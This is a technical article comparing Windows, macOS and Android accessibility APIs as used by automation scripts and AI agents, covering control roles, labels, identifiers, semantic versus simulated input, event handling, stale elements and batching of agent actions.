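Microsoft requires every control that can contain unloaded items to support the first of these patterns, but each provider has to implement it. In 2009, a reader commenting on a Microsoft post about the patterns described an earlier workaround, which was to scroll through the whole list to force every item to load. A client still has to do this when a list does not support the patterns, and it needs a way to recognise the end, such as two consecutive scrolls that produce no new rows.

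Android has no equivalent search for unloaded rows, so services usually scroll and read the window again. A list can report its total number of rows, and each item can report its index. A service that has received 30 rows from a list reporting 5,000 can therefore detect that the tree is incomplete. Some lists can also scroll to a specific row on request. In Compose, Google expects developers of custom lists to add the row count and indexes themselves, so a service cannot rely on either.

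Mac tables have one attribute for all their rows and another for the visible ones. A custom list may supply only the visible rows, so a Mac client may also have to scroll to reach the rest.

### Hidden and covered elements

Trees can also contain elements that the user cannot see. Muryn and colleagues found that Mac applications often leave elements in the tree after they disappear from the screen, and that elements covered by a pop-up may still be marked as visible. They show an example from GitHub Desktop, a program for managing code. A client that aims a mouse click at the bounding box of a covered button will click the pop-up instead.

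A hierarchy records which element contains which, but not which one is in front. On Windows, a dialog and the window behind it can both be in the tree with all their controls. If each has a Cancel button, a search from the desktop finds both, and the labels don't show which one the user could press. The client can avoid this by finding the dialog first and searching only inside it. The `IsOffscreen` property does not help, because it doesn't account for other windows covering the element.

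Android's window list handles the same case better, since it leaves out windows that a dialog blocks. The list does not help when an application draws a pop-up inside its own window, because the pop-up and the page beneath it are then branches of one tree, often side by side. Android gives each node a drawing order relative to the other children of its parent. A client can combine this order with the bounding boxes to estimate what covers what, but the estimate can be wrong because a box may extend well beyond the visible part of an element and the part on top may be transparent.

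## Control types, labels and identifiers

After reading the tree, a client still has to find the element it needs, such as the button that sends a message. It can identify the element by its role, label or developer-assigned identifier. Windows, macOS and Android have fields for all three, but they divide the information differently, so a rule that finds the button on one system may fail on another.

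### Roles

On Windows, a developer chooses from a fixed list of control types. Microsoft's *Control Types and Their Supported Control Patterns* lists 40 of them, with the control patterns that each type must support, may support or normally does not support. For example:

| Control type | Must support | May support | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | None | ExpandCollapse, Invoke, Toggle, Value | None |
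| CheckBox | Toggle | None | None |
| RadioButton | SelectionItem | None | Toggle |
| TabItem | SelectionItem | None | Invoke |
| MenuItem | None | ExpandCollapse, Invoke, SelectionItem, Toggle | None |
| Image | None | GridItem, TableItem | Invoke, SelectionItem |

A client can expect to switch a check box on and off. Buttons vary more. One may send a message, another may toggle bold text, and another may open a list, so Microsoft does not require buttons to support any particular control pattern. The client has to check which patterns each button supports. It should do the same for other control types, because Microsoft allows a customised control to support patterns that the standard one does not.

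If the provider does not specify a control type, the element's type defaults to Custom, according to Microsoft's *Automation Element Property Identifiers*. A client cannot learn anything about the control from this value, but it may be able to from the element's patterns. For example, a Custom element that supports Toggle probably works much like a check box.

macOS describes an element with two strings, a role and an optional subrole. Apple gives the example of a window's close button. Its role is `AXButton`, because it has the same actions and attributes as any other button, and its subrole is `AXCloseButton`, so that a screen reader can tell the user which button it is. Every element must have a role, even if it is only "unknown". The constants listed at Docs.rs include 57 roles.

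A Mac application can also invent its own roles and subroles. Apple recommends keeping an existing role and inventing only the subrole. If a music program has a dial with the role `AXSlider` and an unfamiliar subrole, a client can still treat it as a slider. If the role were invented, the client could not tell from it that the dial has an adjustable value.

Android has no comparable list of roles. A node usually has the class name of its view, such as `android.widget.Button`, and flags for whether it is clickable, checkable, editable, scrollable and so on.

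An Android class name can be misleading because it mainly describes how the developer built the view. A picture can respond to taps, and so can a layout object that holds a whole list row, so the clickable flag is a better guide to these than the class name. A client still needs the class name because the flags omit some information. According to Google, the checked state can apply to a check box, a switch or a toggle button, and a service may use the class name to decide how to describe it.

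The three APIs identify a password field differently. Windows gives it the control type Edit and a separate password property. On macOS its role is `AXTextField` and its subrole is `AXSecureTextField`. Android typically reports the class `android.widget.EditText` and sets the password flag. A client that reads only the control type, role or class would treat the field as an ordinary text box.

Windows and macOS also have a role description for screen readers to speak, such as "push button". It is normally in the user's language, so automation scripts should use the control type or role string instead.

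### Web roles on Windows and macOS

A web page describes its controls once, and the browser has to translate that description for each operating system. Web developers can add roles and labels with ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of attributes defined by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2026), a draft dated 9 April, specifies how browsers should report each ARIA role. Some of its mappings are:

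| Web role | Windows control type | macOS role (and subrole) |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Button | `AXButton` |
| Button that stays pressed | Button | `AXCheckBox` (`AXToggle`) |
| Button that opens a pop-up | Button | `AXPopUpButton` |
| Switch | Button | `AXCheckBox` (`AXSwitch`) |
| Tab | TabItem | `AXRadioButton` (`AXTabButton`) |
| Single-line text box | Edit | `AXTextField` |
| Multi-line text box | Edit | `AXTextArea` |
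| Heading | Text | `AXHeading` |
| List item | ListItem | `AXGroup` |
| Paragraph | Text | `AXGroup` |
| Dialog | Pane | `AXGroup` (`AXApplicationDialog`) |
| Main content of the page | Group | `AXGroup` (`AXLandmarkMain`) |

The Windows types can be broader than the Mac roles. For example, the four kinds of button in the table are all Button on Windows. For many other web roles, the Mac role is broader. More than 40 web roles become `AXGroup` on macOS, while about 25 become Group on Windows. The Mac subrole distinguishes many of the roles that become `AXGroup`, but a paragraph, a list item and a figure all have that role and no subrole. On Windows, the browser also puts the original web role in a property called `AriaRole`, which is usually the most precise information available to a client reading a web page.

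The 57 roles listed at Docs.rs do not include `AXHeading`. A Mac client that ignores roles outside that list could therefore miss the headings on a web page, which are often the quickest way to find the right part of a long page.

On the web, a missing label can also affect an element's role. W3C instructs browsers to report a form or region as a landmark (a major part of the page that a user can jump to) only if it has a label. A script that looks for the "Payment" form by its landmark may therefore find nothing if the developer left out the label.

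Browsers generally use the ARIA role even if the underlying element suggests a different one. In W3C's example, a developer has turned a text field into a spin button (a number box with up and down arrows). The browser should report it as Spinner on Windows and `AXIncrementor` on macOS. This lets developers describe custom controls accurately, but a mistaken ARIA role also replaces a correct built-in one.

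Microsoft says that a standard radio button does not support the Toggle pattern, but W3C lists both Toggle and SelectionItem for radio buttons on web pages. An automation tool tested only on desktop programs may therefore encounter unexpected patterns in a browser.

The draft also has a column for Android, but its role entries are marked "TBD". Chromium's *Chrome Accessibility on Android* notes that Android's attributes and standards differ from those of the web and other platforms. W3C is still revising the tables, and its *CSS Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* refers to a later draft dated 28 May 2026.

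### Label fields

Each system has several fields that could contain a useful label:

| Content | Windows | macOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text shown on the control | `Name` | `AXTitle` | Text |
| Label for a control that shows no text | `Name` | `AXDescription` | Content description |
| Reference to another element that acts as the label | `LabeledBy` | `AXTitleUIElement` | Labeled-by list |
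| Extra explanation | `HelpText`, `FullDescription` | `AXHelp` | Tooltip text, supplemental description |
| Prompt in an empty text box | Often `HelpText` | `AXPlaceholderValue` | Hint text |
| Contents of a text box | Value pattern | `AXValue` | Text |

Windows is the simplest of the three, because `Name` holds the label whether or not it is visible. If `Name` is empty, the client can try the element that `LabeledBy` refers to, and then `HelpText`. If `HelpText` is also empty, the developer may have left it blank, or the provider may not support the property. UI Automation returns an empty string in both cases, according to Microsoft's *UI Automation Properties for Clients*.

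On macOS, `AXTitle` is the text an element displays, such as "OK" on a button. `AXDescription` is a short phrase for the element's purpose, and Apple's example is "font size" for a slider in a font panel. A client should normally try the title first, then the description, then the element that `AXTitleUIElement` refers to. `AXHelp` is a reasonable last resort, though it may contain a whole sentence of instructions.

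For web pages, the division between title and description is less certain. W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2*, in an earlier draft (2022), mapped visible labels to `AXTitle` and all others to `AXDescription`. The April 2026 draft drops this rule and maps labels set with the ARIA attribute `aria-label` to `AXTitle`, although developers often use that attribute for buttons that show only an icon. Browsers may follow either version, so clients should check both fields.

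The meaning of `AXValue` depends on the element's role. For a text box it is what the user has typed, for a check box it is whether the box is ticked, and for static text it is usually the words on the screen. A client searching a Mac window for text should therefore check the values of static text elements and treat the values of text boxes as data.

On Android, a node's text property contains the label for a button, but for a text box it contains whatever the user has entered. If the box is empty, the property can contain the hint instead, which a separate flag indicates. A client that treats text as the label of every node might call the same box "Search contacts" before the user types and "Maria" afterwards. For text boxes, the client should try the labeled-by list and the hint before the text property.

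For other Android nodes, it makes sense to try the content description before the text. Google says that a content description may replace the description an assistive tool would otherwise work out from the node and the nodes below it. If the content description is empty, the client can use the node's text, then the text of the nodes below it.

A supplemental description only adds information. Google's example is a drop-down list for choosing a font family, which might display its current setting, "Arial", and have the supplemental description "font family". A script should look for "font family", because the displayed text changes whenever the user picks another font.

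Android also has a state description, which puts a control's current state into words, such as "muted". It is useful for checking whether an action worked but unsuitable for finding the control again, since it changes with the state.

### Labels on parents and neighbours

The label for a text box is usually a separate element beside or above it, like "Open:" in the Run dialog. If the developer or the interface toolkit has linked the two, a client can find the box's label through `LabeledBy`, `AXTitleUIElement` or Android's labeled-by list.

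Android used to let a client follow this link from the label to the control as well. Google deprecated that method in API level 36 (Android 16) because the newer way of adding labels does not automatically set the value it returns. An older automation tool that looks up which box the word "Email" labels may therefore find nothing, even though the link exists.

On the web, a developer can use the attribute `aria-labelledby` to label a control with text from another part of the page. The browser copies the text into the control's name, so the client can usually read it without looking up the labelling element. W3C also tells browsers to include a reference to that element when it is in the accessibility tree. On macOS they should do this only if there is a single such element, because `AXTitleUIElement` cannot refer to several. A separate W3C specification, *Accessible Name and Description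 Computation 1.2* (2026), gives the exact rules for choosing a name.

If no label is linked to a text box, a client has to guess from the layout. In an English form, the label is often the nearest text to the left of the box or just above it. In an Arabic or Hebrew form, it is more likely to be on the right. The guess is least reliable where boxes are close together, and a mistake can put a phone number in the postcode field.

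Sometimes the useful label belongs to an element higher in the tree. Two radio buttons may be labelled "Yes" and "No", while the question they answer is the label of the group around them. In a list of files, every row may have a "Delete" button, and only the file name elsewhere in the row distinguishes them. A client that passes a language model only the buttons and their own labels leaves out the information needed to choose the right one.

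Android settings screens often have a row that contains the text "Wi-Fi" and a switch. The row may be clickable while the switch has no label, or the switch may be clickable while the label is in a separate text node. A client can look for the smallest subtree that contains both the text and an element it can operate. It needs the same search for the Compose button described earlier, where the text "Like" is in a node below the clickable one.

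### Identifiers

A developer can also give an element an identifier, a short string that users normally don't see. The identifier is `AutomationId` on Windows, `AXIdentifier` on macOS, and the view's resource name on Android.

Microsoft's *Using UI Automation for Automated Testing* recommends that test scripts find elements by `AutomationId` rather than `Name`, but says applications do not have to support `AutomationId`. When they do, the identifier distinguishes an element only from its siblings, the other elements directly below the same parent. The same identifier may appear elsewhere on the desktop. If two copies of an application are open, for example, both may have an element called "SystemMenuBar", so a script should search only inside the right window.

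Microsoft also warns that an `AutomationId` may change between versions or even builds of an application. A company that automates its own software can ask its developers to keep the identifiers stable, but one that automates someone else's should expect to retest its scripts after each update.

Windows has a second identifier, `RuntimeId`, which is a list of integers. It is unique on the desktop while the element exists, but Windows can later reuse it for another element. A script can therefore use it to check whether two references lead to the same element during one run, but can't rely on a saved value to identify the element in a later run. Microsoft tells clients to use these values only for comparison, since their format may change.

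Mac developers set `AXIdentifier` mainly for automated tests, and VoiceOver does not read it aloud. As with `AutomationId`, a script should search for it within one window and check that only one element matches. Developers who do not write interface tests have little reason to set it, so many controls may lack a useful identifier.

An Android resource name includes the application's package, as in `com.example.chat:id/send`, which prevents confusion with a button in another application. The same name can still appear more than once in a window, because the rows of a list usually come from the same layout. Google says that resource names are mainly for test automation. A service receives them only if it sets the `FLAG_REPORT_VIEW_IDS` flag, so a name may be missing because the service did not set it. Nodes can also have a separate unique ID, but this may be empty.

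### A Send button and an unlabelled microphone

Suppose a chat application has a button with the word "Send" and another that shows only a microphone. Both are standard buttons. The developer has given each an identifier but has not written a label for the microphone. The following table is an illustration based on the definitions of the fields:

| Information | Windows | macOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
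| Send: role | Button | `AXButton` | `android.widget.Button`, clickable |
| Send: label | `Name`: "Send" | `AXTitle`: "Send" | Text: "Send" |
| Send: other label fields | `HelpText`: empty | `AXDescription`: none | Content description: none |
| Send: identifier | `SendButton` | `send-button` | `com.example.chat:id/send` |
| Microphone: role | Button | `AXButton` | `android.widget.ImageButton`, clickable |
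| Microphone: label | `Name`: empty | `AXTitle`: none | Text: none |
| Microphone: other label fields | `HelpText`: empty | `AXDescription`: none | Content description: none |
| Microphone: identifier | `MicButton` | `mic-button` | `com.example.chat:id/mic` |

Like Apple's unlabelled print button, the microphone button has a correct role but no label. The only clue to its purpose is its identifier, `mic-button`, which a person or a language model could guess means "microphone". An identifier such as `button7` would not help. Even the correct guess leaves some doubt, because pressing the button might record a voice message, start dictation or mute a call.

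The developer could fix this without changing the picture on the button by writing "Record voice message" in `Name`, `AXDescription` or the content description, depending on the system.

If the developer had not used a standard button for the microphone, the role could be missing as well. Windows might report a Custom element with no name. Android might report a plain `android.view.View`, perhaps with the clickable flag set. On the Mac, the microphone might be absent from the tree, as custom views can be under the older interface.

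### Translation and updates

In a German version of the chat application, the label "Send" becomes "Senden", so a script that looks for an exact match fails. A search that accepts partial matches, like Android's, would find "Senden" by luck, but it would not find the French "Envoyer". In the English version, it might also return an unrelated "Send feedback" button.

The sample code in TetraLogical's *Android accessibility* (2022) shows why identifiers are more reliable here. The button's ID, `my_button`, is written directly in the layout, while its text refers to an entry in a list of strings that a developer can translate without changing the layout. Microsoft likewise says that an `AutomationId`, where there is one, is the same in every language. The script already has to find the unlabelled microphone by its identifier, so running it in German adds no further difficulty.

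A script for an application without useful identifiers can keep a list of labels for each language. This takes more work to maintain, because a translator may change "Senden" to "Nachricht senden" in a later release. Narrowing the search by role and window reduces wrong matches, but it does not help when the expected label has changed.

Labels can also change without an update. An email program may label a folder "Inbox (3)" and change it to "Inbox (4)" when the next message arrives. Searching for labels that begin with "Inbox" would handle this case. Position is often less stable than the label. Microsoft gives the example of the list of running applications in Windows Task Manager. Items come and go outside the script's control, so selecting the fourth item may give a different result each time.

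Updates can also break scripts that use identifiers. If a developer renames `SendButton` to `SubmitButton`, the search finds nothing and the script can stop safely. A button that keeps its identifier but changes purpose is more dangerous. If `button2` sends a message in one version and deletes the draft in the next, a script that checks only the identifier would delete the draft.

A script can guard against this by searching for the identifier and then checking the role and label before it acts. If the label has changed or several elements match, the script should stop or ask a person. The check has to allow for translated labels, but it only has to recognise one button, not search the whole window for it.

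AI agents that reread the tree at every step are less sensitive to wording, since a language model can recognise that "Senden" or "Send now" probably does the same job as "Send". An agent that saves a successful sequence and replays it loses much of this advantage if it stores only the original label, because the replay then searches for a fixed string, as an ordinary script does.

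## Performing actions and detecting changes

Once a client has found the Send button, it can press it in two ways. It can request a semantic action, which asks the application to run the button's own code, or it can use synthetic input, which simulates a click or touch at a screen position or a key press sent to the control with keyboard focus. Either can fail without an error, so the client also needs a way to check what happened.

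### Semantic actions

The most common requests look like this on the three systems:

| Task | Windows | macOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | `Invoke` | `AXPress` | `ACTION_CLICK` |
| Switch a check box | `Toggle` | `AXPress` | `ACTION_CLICK` |
| Replace the text in a box | `SetValue` | Set `AXValue` | `ACTION_SET_TEXT` |
| Open a drop-down list | `Expand` | Set `AXExpanded`, or `AXPress` | `ACTION_EXPAND` or `ACTION_CLICK` |

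The Mac entries for check boxes and text boxes follow *IToggleProvider Interface* and *IValueProvider Interface*, from the documentation for Avalonia, a toolkit for building desktop applications. Both list the matching calls on Windows and macOS.

On Windows, each method in the table belongs to a control pattern. The Invoke pattern is for controls that do one thing and keep no state. These controls can also support other patterns. Microsoft's *Invoke Control Pattern* gives the example of Excel's Fill Color button, where `Invoke` fills the selected cells with the current colour and `Expand`, from the ExpandCollapse pattern, opens the menu of colours. A script that calls `Invoke` to open the menu would recolour the cells instead.

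A check box has the Toggle pattern because it keeps its state. According to Microsoft's *Toggle Control Pattern*, each call moves the control to its next state in a fixed order: on, off and, for some controls, indeterminate. For example, a folder's check box might be indeterminate when the user has selected only some of the files inside. No method sets a state directly, so a three-state box needs two calls to go from off to on. A client should read the state before the first call and after each one, or it may untick a box that was already ticked.

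The Value pattern takes a string, which the control need not display as text. Microsoft's *Value Control Pattern* gives the example of a colour picker in Word that converts "yellow" into the corresponding colour. The control should be enabled and editable before a client sets its value.

The patterns an element supports can change while the program runs. For example, a multi-line text box supports scrolling only when it contains more text than it can display, as Microsoft's *UI Automation Control Patterns Overview* explains. A client should therefore request a pattern shortly before using it.

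macOS has fewer named actions and relies more on attributes that a client can set. The client calls `AXUIElementPerformAction` to press a button and `AXUIElementSetAttributeValue` to put text in a box. On Android, it calls `performAction` on a node, with the action's ID and any arguments, such as the text to enter.

### Synthetic input

To click a button with synthetic input, a client usually calculates the centre of the button's bounding box, moves the pointer there, and sends a press and a release. The application handles these events much like those from a real mouse, so synthetic input is useful for drawing, dragging, and operating controls that have code for mouse clicks but none for accessibility.

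The main drawback of simulated input is that the client has to share the pointer, keyboard and screen with the user. A semantic action avoids this. According to RubyDoc.info's *AX::Element#perform*, which documents a Mac library, the request runs the same method as a click without moving the pointer.

An agent that uses the mouse for a long task can make the computer unusable until it finishes. *UFO²* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Windows agent that can instead work in a second desktop session, shown as a window on the user's desktop. The session has separate mouse and keyboard input, so the user can continue working.

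On Android, an accessibility service can send simulated touches with `dispatchGesture`, available since Android 7.0. The service has to declare that it performs gestures. It describes each gesture as one or more strokes, each with a path, a start time and a duration. A tap is a short stroke at one point, and a swipe is a longer one between two points. Starting a gesture cancels any other gesture in progress, including the user's. Android later reports whether the gesture was completed or cancelled, but "completed" only means that Android delivered the touches, so the button being pressed may not have responded.

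### Actions that do nothing and clicks that miss

An element can list an action that has no effect. Andersen (2005), in *AXUIElementPerformAction kAXPressAction on Button does nothing*, described a Mac program that tried to close a dialog by pressing one of its buttons. The button was enabled and visibly went down, and macOS returned a success code, but the dialog stayed open. A reply on the mailing list suggested that applications written for an older Mac programming interface would probably ignore the action, because their dialog code waited for the number of the item the user had clicked.

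In *NSView::sendEvent() with properties from a button's AXUIElementRef, is it possible?*, Fielitz (2009) describes a similar problem with Adobe Illustrator. Simulated key presses worked for OK and Cancel, but pressing any other button through the accessibility API only highlighted it. Both cases are old, but the same fault can still occur wherever a developer writes separate code for clicks and accessibility actions and tests only the clicks.

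The result of a call is weak evidence of whether it worked. According to Hammerspoon, an application on macOS may accept an action and then not perform it. An action that opens a dialog may also appear to time out while the application waits for the user's answer, so the client receives an error even though the action worked. When a client sets an attribute, the application can refuse the new value, and macOS may return no error even if the attribute is read-only. The client has to read the value back to confirm the change.

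`Invoke` on Windows returns no information about what the control did. Microsoft requires providers to return from the call immediately, but a badly written provider may wait until the action finishes. If the button opens a modal dialog, which blocks the rest of the application until someone closes it, the script can't press OK in the dialog because its call to `Invoke` hasn't returned. Microsoft's *InvokePattern.Invoke Method* suggests making the call from a separate thread to avoid this.

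An application may not respond to text set through an accessibility API, even when the right text appears in the box. For example, a web form might enable its Submit button only after the page receives key presses in the postcode box. A client that sets the value directly produces no key presses, so Submit may stay disabled. A list of suggested addresses may not appear for the same reason. Forms that respond to any change in the value work normally. If Submit stays disabled, the client can clear the box, give it keyboard focus and type the postcode with synthetic key presses.

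Synthetic input fails when the screen has changed since the client last read it. A pop-up that appears over the Send button receives the click meant for the button, and a chat window that takes keyboard focus while the client is typing a postcode receives the remaining characters. Windows can return a documented error code earlier if an element has no clickable point, but once the client has coordinates, the click goes to whatever is at that position.

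Many tools combine accessibility methods with mouse events. The click command in agent-desktop, a tool for operating Mac applications, tries the available accessibility methods before falling back on mouse events. This fallback can press a button twice, as can a retry after a timeout. The command's response can include the element's role, states and value after the click.

### Events and notifications

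All three systems can notify a client when a window changes, so the client can avoid rereading it every second, when most reads would find nothing new.

On Windows, the client registers an event handler, a function that UI Automation calls when an event arrives. The client chooses which kind of event and which part of the tree to watch. Microsoft's *Subscribing to UI Automation Events* lists separate methods for changes in focus, properties and tree structure, notifications that an application sends deliberately, and other events. A script waiting for a check box to change can watch only that box's toggle state, which produces far fewer events than watching the whole desktop.

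A Mac client creates an AXObserver for one application, then specifies which notifications to receive and from which elements. An Android service's configuration lists the types of accessibility event to receive. Android passes those events to the service, which can then request the node each event came from.

An application or its provider has to send events, so some changes may go unreported. Microsoft warns that the standard proxies for Win32 and Windows Forms controls do not raise an event for every property change. On the Mac, developers can choose their own notification names and do not have to send the standard ones, so Hammerspoon's documentation tells users to expect some trial and error.

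Mac notifications can also fail for only some of a client's users. *kAXSelectedTextChangedNotification not received after restart, until launching Accessibility Inspector*, a developer forum post, describes a client that received notifications about moved windows and changed values but, for many new users, none about selected text. Its developers could reproduce the problem by removing the client's Accessibility permission and restarting the computer. The selected-text notifications began only after someone opened Accessibility Inspector, Apple's tool for examining the accessibility tree.

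Other events arrive when nothing has changed. In an example from Microsoft's *UI Automation Events Overview*, a user moves to a text field and then clicks a button to update it. The provider raises a text-changed event even if the text is the same as before. Microsoft also tells providers to raise the `Invoked` event before performing an action that is slow or needs user input, so a script that treats `Invoked` as proof that an upload has finished may continue too soon.

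Some programs produce too many events. When a program wrote large amounts of text to a Windows console, NVDA could seem to freeze or stop following keyboard focus. NVDA's developers changed the event handler to store events until the main thread was ready for them and to merge duplicates from the same element. Windows 10 version 1809 added an option to filter out duplicate events before they reach the client. According to Microsoft's *IUIAutomation6::put_CoalesceEvents method (uiautomationclient.h)*, the option is off by default.

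On Android, an accessibility service can set a short delay for most event types, during which a newer event replaces a waiting one of the same type. Developers can also set a minimum time between content-change events from a node, which would suit a progress bar that changes many times a second.

Merging events does no harm when the client needs only the latest state, such as the final position of a progress bar, but it can hide a brief message. If a status line changes from "Sending" to "Failed" to "Ready" within a tenth of a second, a client that reads it after one merged event finds only "Ready".

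### Out-of-date elements

Anything a client has read may be out of date by the time it acts. On Windows, a client can refresh cached labels by calling `BuildUpdatedCache`, which returns a new reference to the element with the updated labels. Microsoft notes that existing references do not change, so a script that reads `CachedName` from the old reference still gets the old label, while `CurrentName` returns the new one.

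In Windows UI Automation, reading a current property of an element that no longer exists, or performing an action on it, fails with the error "element not available". Windows uses the same error for a list row that is not loaded, so the client should try loading the row before concluding that it has gone. A disabled element has a separate error code.

The client's own action may remove the element. Pressing the OK button often closes the dialog that contains it, so a handler for the `Invoked` event may get an error when it requests the button's name. Microsoft recommends caching the properties that the handler will need.

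A Mac client gets a fresh value each time it reads an attribute, so it has no cached labels unless it stores them. Its reference to an element can still become invalid, for example when a window closes or the application quits. Docs.rs lists separate macOS errors for an invalid element and for "cannot complete", which a slow application may cause. Hammerspoon's `isValid` method tests whether a reference still works.

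On Android, the service works with a read-only copy of each node. If the user edits a text box, the copy keeps the old text until the service calls `refresh`, which updates it from the current view. Actions apply to the view itself, not to the copy.

This difference can make a service act on the wrong row in a scrolling list, because Android lists usually reuse views for new rows. Suppose a service reads a row for Invoice 12 and keeps the node for its Delete button. The user then scrolls, and the application reuses the row for Invoice 40. The service's copy of the row still contains "Invoice 12", but clicking the saved node now deletes Invoice 40. The service can reduce this risk by refreshing the row and checking the invoice number immediately before it acts.

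### A dialog that closes before the press

Suppose a program displays a "Reconnecting" dialog with a Cancel button, and closes the dialog automatically when the connection returns. The main window has a Delete button directly behind Cancel. The problem arises in this order:

1. The client reads the dialog and finds that Cancel is enabled.
2. The client decides to press Cancel.
3. The connection returns, and the program closes the dialog.
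4. The client tries to press Cancel.

A semantic action normally fails safely when its target element no longer exists. Windows returns "element not available", and the .NET source file *System\Windows\Automation\ElementNotAvailableException.cs* lists a closed dialog as one of the causes. macOS returns the invalid-element error, and Android's `performAction` returns `false`. A synthetic click at the old coordinates instead presses whatever control is now there, such as a Delete button.

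The longer a client takes to choose an action, the more likely the interface is to change first. A simple script may need a few milliseconds. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the language model took an average of about 10 seconds for each decision, long enough for a dialog to close. Web pages cause the same problem for ordinary scripts. UiPath's *The UiElement is no longer valid*, a help page for an office-automation product, describes pages that reload after a script has found an element but before it has acted.

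Checking the button again just before pressing it shortens the gap, but the dialog can still close between the check and a synthetic click. A semantic action is safer because the application has to find the button to press it. However, a semantic action does not help if the same button changes purpose. If the program keeps the dialog open and changes "Cancel" to "Retry", the press succeeds and starts another connection attempt.

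### Read, act, read again and check

A client can catch most of these failures by reading the window before and after each action:

1. **Read.** Find exactly one element that matches, and decide what change would show that the action worked. Subscribe to any useful events now, since a fast application may respond before a later subscription takes effect.
2. **Act.** Check that the element still exists, is enabled and has the expected label, then perform the action.
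3. **Read again.** Wait for an event or a short time limit, and reread the relevant part of the window in either case.
4. **Check.** Continue if the expected change has happened. If an error message or another unexpected window has appeared, choose a new action based on what is there now.

If the client detects no change, it should usually wait and read once more before trying anything else. Repeating `SetValue` with the same text is normally harmless, but repeating `Toggle` reverses a change that the client has not yet detected.

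The change to look for depends on the purpose of the action. After a program presses Send, an empty text box suggests that the application accepted the message. Finding the message in the conversation is better evidence, although the server may still reject the message.

### Several actions for each model decision

An AI agent normally calls its language model before every action, which makes the agent slow. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of calls by having the model plan several actions from one reading of the interface. Before each action, their program uses UI Automation to check that the control is still visible and enabled, and it reads the interface again afterward. If a check fails, the program stops and the model makes a new plan from the current state of the window.

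In one example, the model planned to click Paste, Quick Style and Grid Filled. After the click on Quick Style, the program found that Grid Filled was no longer available, probably because the layout had changed, and stopped. In another, the agent used a single model call to select a heading in Word and centre it. Selecting the heading did not affect the Center button, so both actions could be carried out.

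Zhang and colleagues compared this method with choosing one action at a time. They used two sets of Windows tasks, Windows Agent Arena and OSWorld-W, and two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. The step counts include only tasks that the agent solved with both methods:

| Task set | Model | Tasks solved both ways | Average steps, one action at a time | Average steps, batched | Overall success rate, one action at a time → batched |
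|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Agent Arena | GPT-4o | 30 | 10.00 | 8.78 | 23.4% → 23.4% |
| Windows Agent Arena | o1 | 32 | 9.95 | 8.85 | 25.3% → 24.7% |
| OSWorld-W | GPT-4o | 10 | 13.30 | 7.40 | 22.4% → 24.5% |
| OSWorld-W | o1 | 10 | 6.80 | 3.30 | 24.5% → 26.5% |

Batching reduced the number of steps by 11 to 12% on Windows Agent Arena and by 44 to 51% on OSWorld-W. Each step requires a model call of about 10 seconds, so batching saves roughly 12 seconds per task for GPT-4o on Windows Agent Arena and 35 seconds for o1 on OSWorld-W.

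The larger reduction on OSWorld-W may come from its office tasks, which make up 27 of its 49 tasks. In these, an agent can often select something and then format it without changing the available controls. However, the OSWorld-W averages are based on only 10 tasks, and tasks that the agent solved both ways are probably among the easier ones.

Batching barely changed the success rates. In both Windows Agent Arena (154 tasks) and OSWorld-W (49 tasks), every difference between the paired success rates amounts to a single task. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect on reliability.

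A control can be visible and enabled even when pressing it is no longer the right action. Suppose an agent plans to replace an old draft with a new message and then press Send, but the text box still contains the old draft after the agent tries to enter the new text. If the agent checks only that Send is visible and enabled, the check passes and it sends the old draft. UI Automation's visibility property also doesn't account for covering windows, so the agent might continue with its planned actions even if a pop-up covers the control.

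The program could also check labels and the result of each action, which would take little time compared with a model call. It would be safer to end the batch before any action that is hard to undo, such as sending a message, so that the model first receives a fresh reading of the window.

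## Why some applications expose rich metadata and others almost none

Two applications can look almost the same but have very different accessibility trees. Most of the difference comes from their toolkits, the libraries of ready-made buttons, lists and text boxes that developers use to build interfaces. Chromium's *UI Automation* explains that the provider side of the Windows API is meant for toolkits and for applications that draw their own content. Applications built with a toolkit get the provider code its makers wrote, but a developer who draws controls by hand has to write that code for each control.

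### Standard controls and drawn ones

A standard check box reports its role, state and caption automatically, and normally still does after the developer changes its colours or font. The metadata disappears when the developer replaces the control with code that paints a square and a tick and tests whether a click fell inside the square, because the operating system has no record that the result is a check box.

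On Windows, a control that an application draws itself sometimes has its own window. UI Automation's default provider can report that window, typically as a Pane with a position but no state. If the application paints the control as part of a larger window, UI Automation has no element for it.

Developers can also build a control from the wrong standard component. Muryn and colleagues describe Mac buttons made by attaching a click handler to a generic component, such as a table cell. A button made from a table cell works with a mouse, but its role is "cell", so a script that searches for buttons doesn't find it.

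Writing the missing provider can be a lot of work. For a row of five rating stars that the application draws itself, the developer has to decide whether to report five buttons or one slider with a value from 1 to 5. The code then has to supply positions, handle actions and send an event whenever the rating changes.

### One interface, three translations

Cross-platform toolkits let a developer write an interface once for several operating systems. Many of them draw their own controls, so they need their own description of each control and code that translates it for each system's accessibility API. Chromium's *Accessibility Overview* notes that even an element's main text has a different name on each system. If a toolkit has good translation code for only one system, the same application exposes good metadata there and poor metadata elsewhere.

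| Toolkit (standard controls) | Windows | macOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qt | UI Automation elements | AX elements | Virtual nodes |
| Java Swing | Little beyond the window frame in UI Automation; full tree through Java Access Bridge | AX elements | Not available |
| JavaFX | UI Automation elements | AX elements | Rarely used |
| Jetpack Compose and its desktop version | As for Swing | AX elements | Nodes |
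| Flutter | Elements, through code taken from Chromium | AX elements | Virtual nodes |

The gap is largest for Swing, an older Java toolkit that many office programs still use. Swing controls expose detailed descriptions through Java's own accessibility API. On the Mac, Java passes these descriptions to the system, and an ordinary client can read an invoice form field by field. On Windows, they go to Java Access Bridge, a separate interface that is off by default and needs specific support from the client. A UI Automation client finds only a window, its title-bar buttons and an empty area where the form should be. The widely used Windows screen readers NVDA and JAWS support the bridge, so a developer who tests the form with either may reasonably conclude that it is accessible. The desktop version of Compose runs inside a Swing window and has the same problem on Windows.

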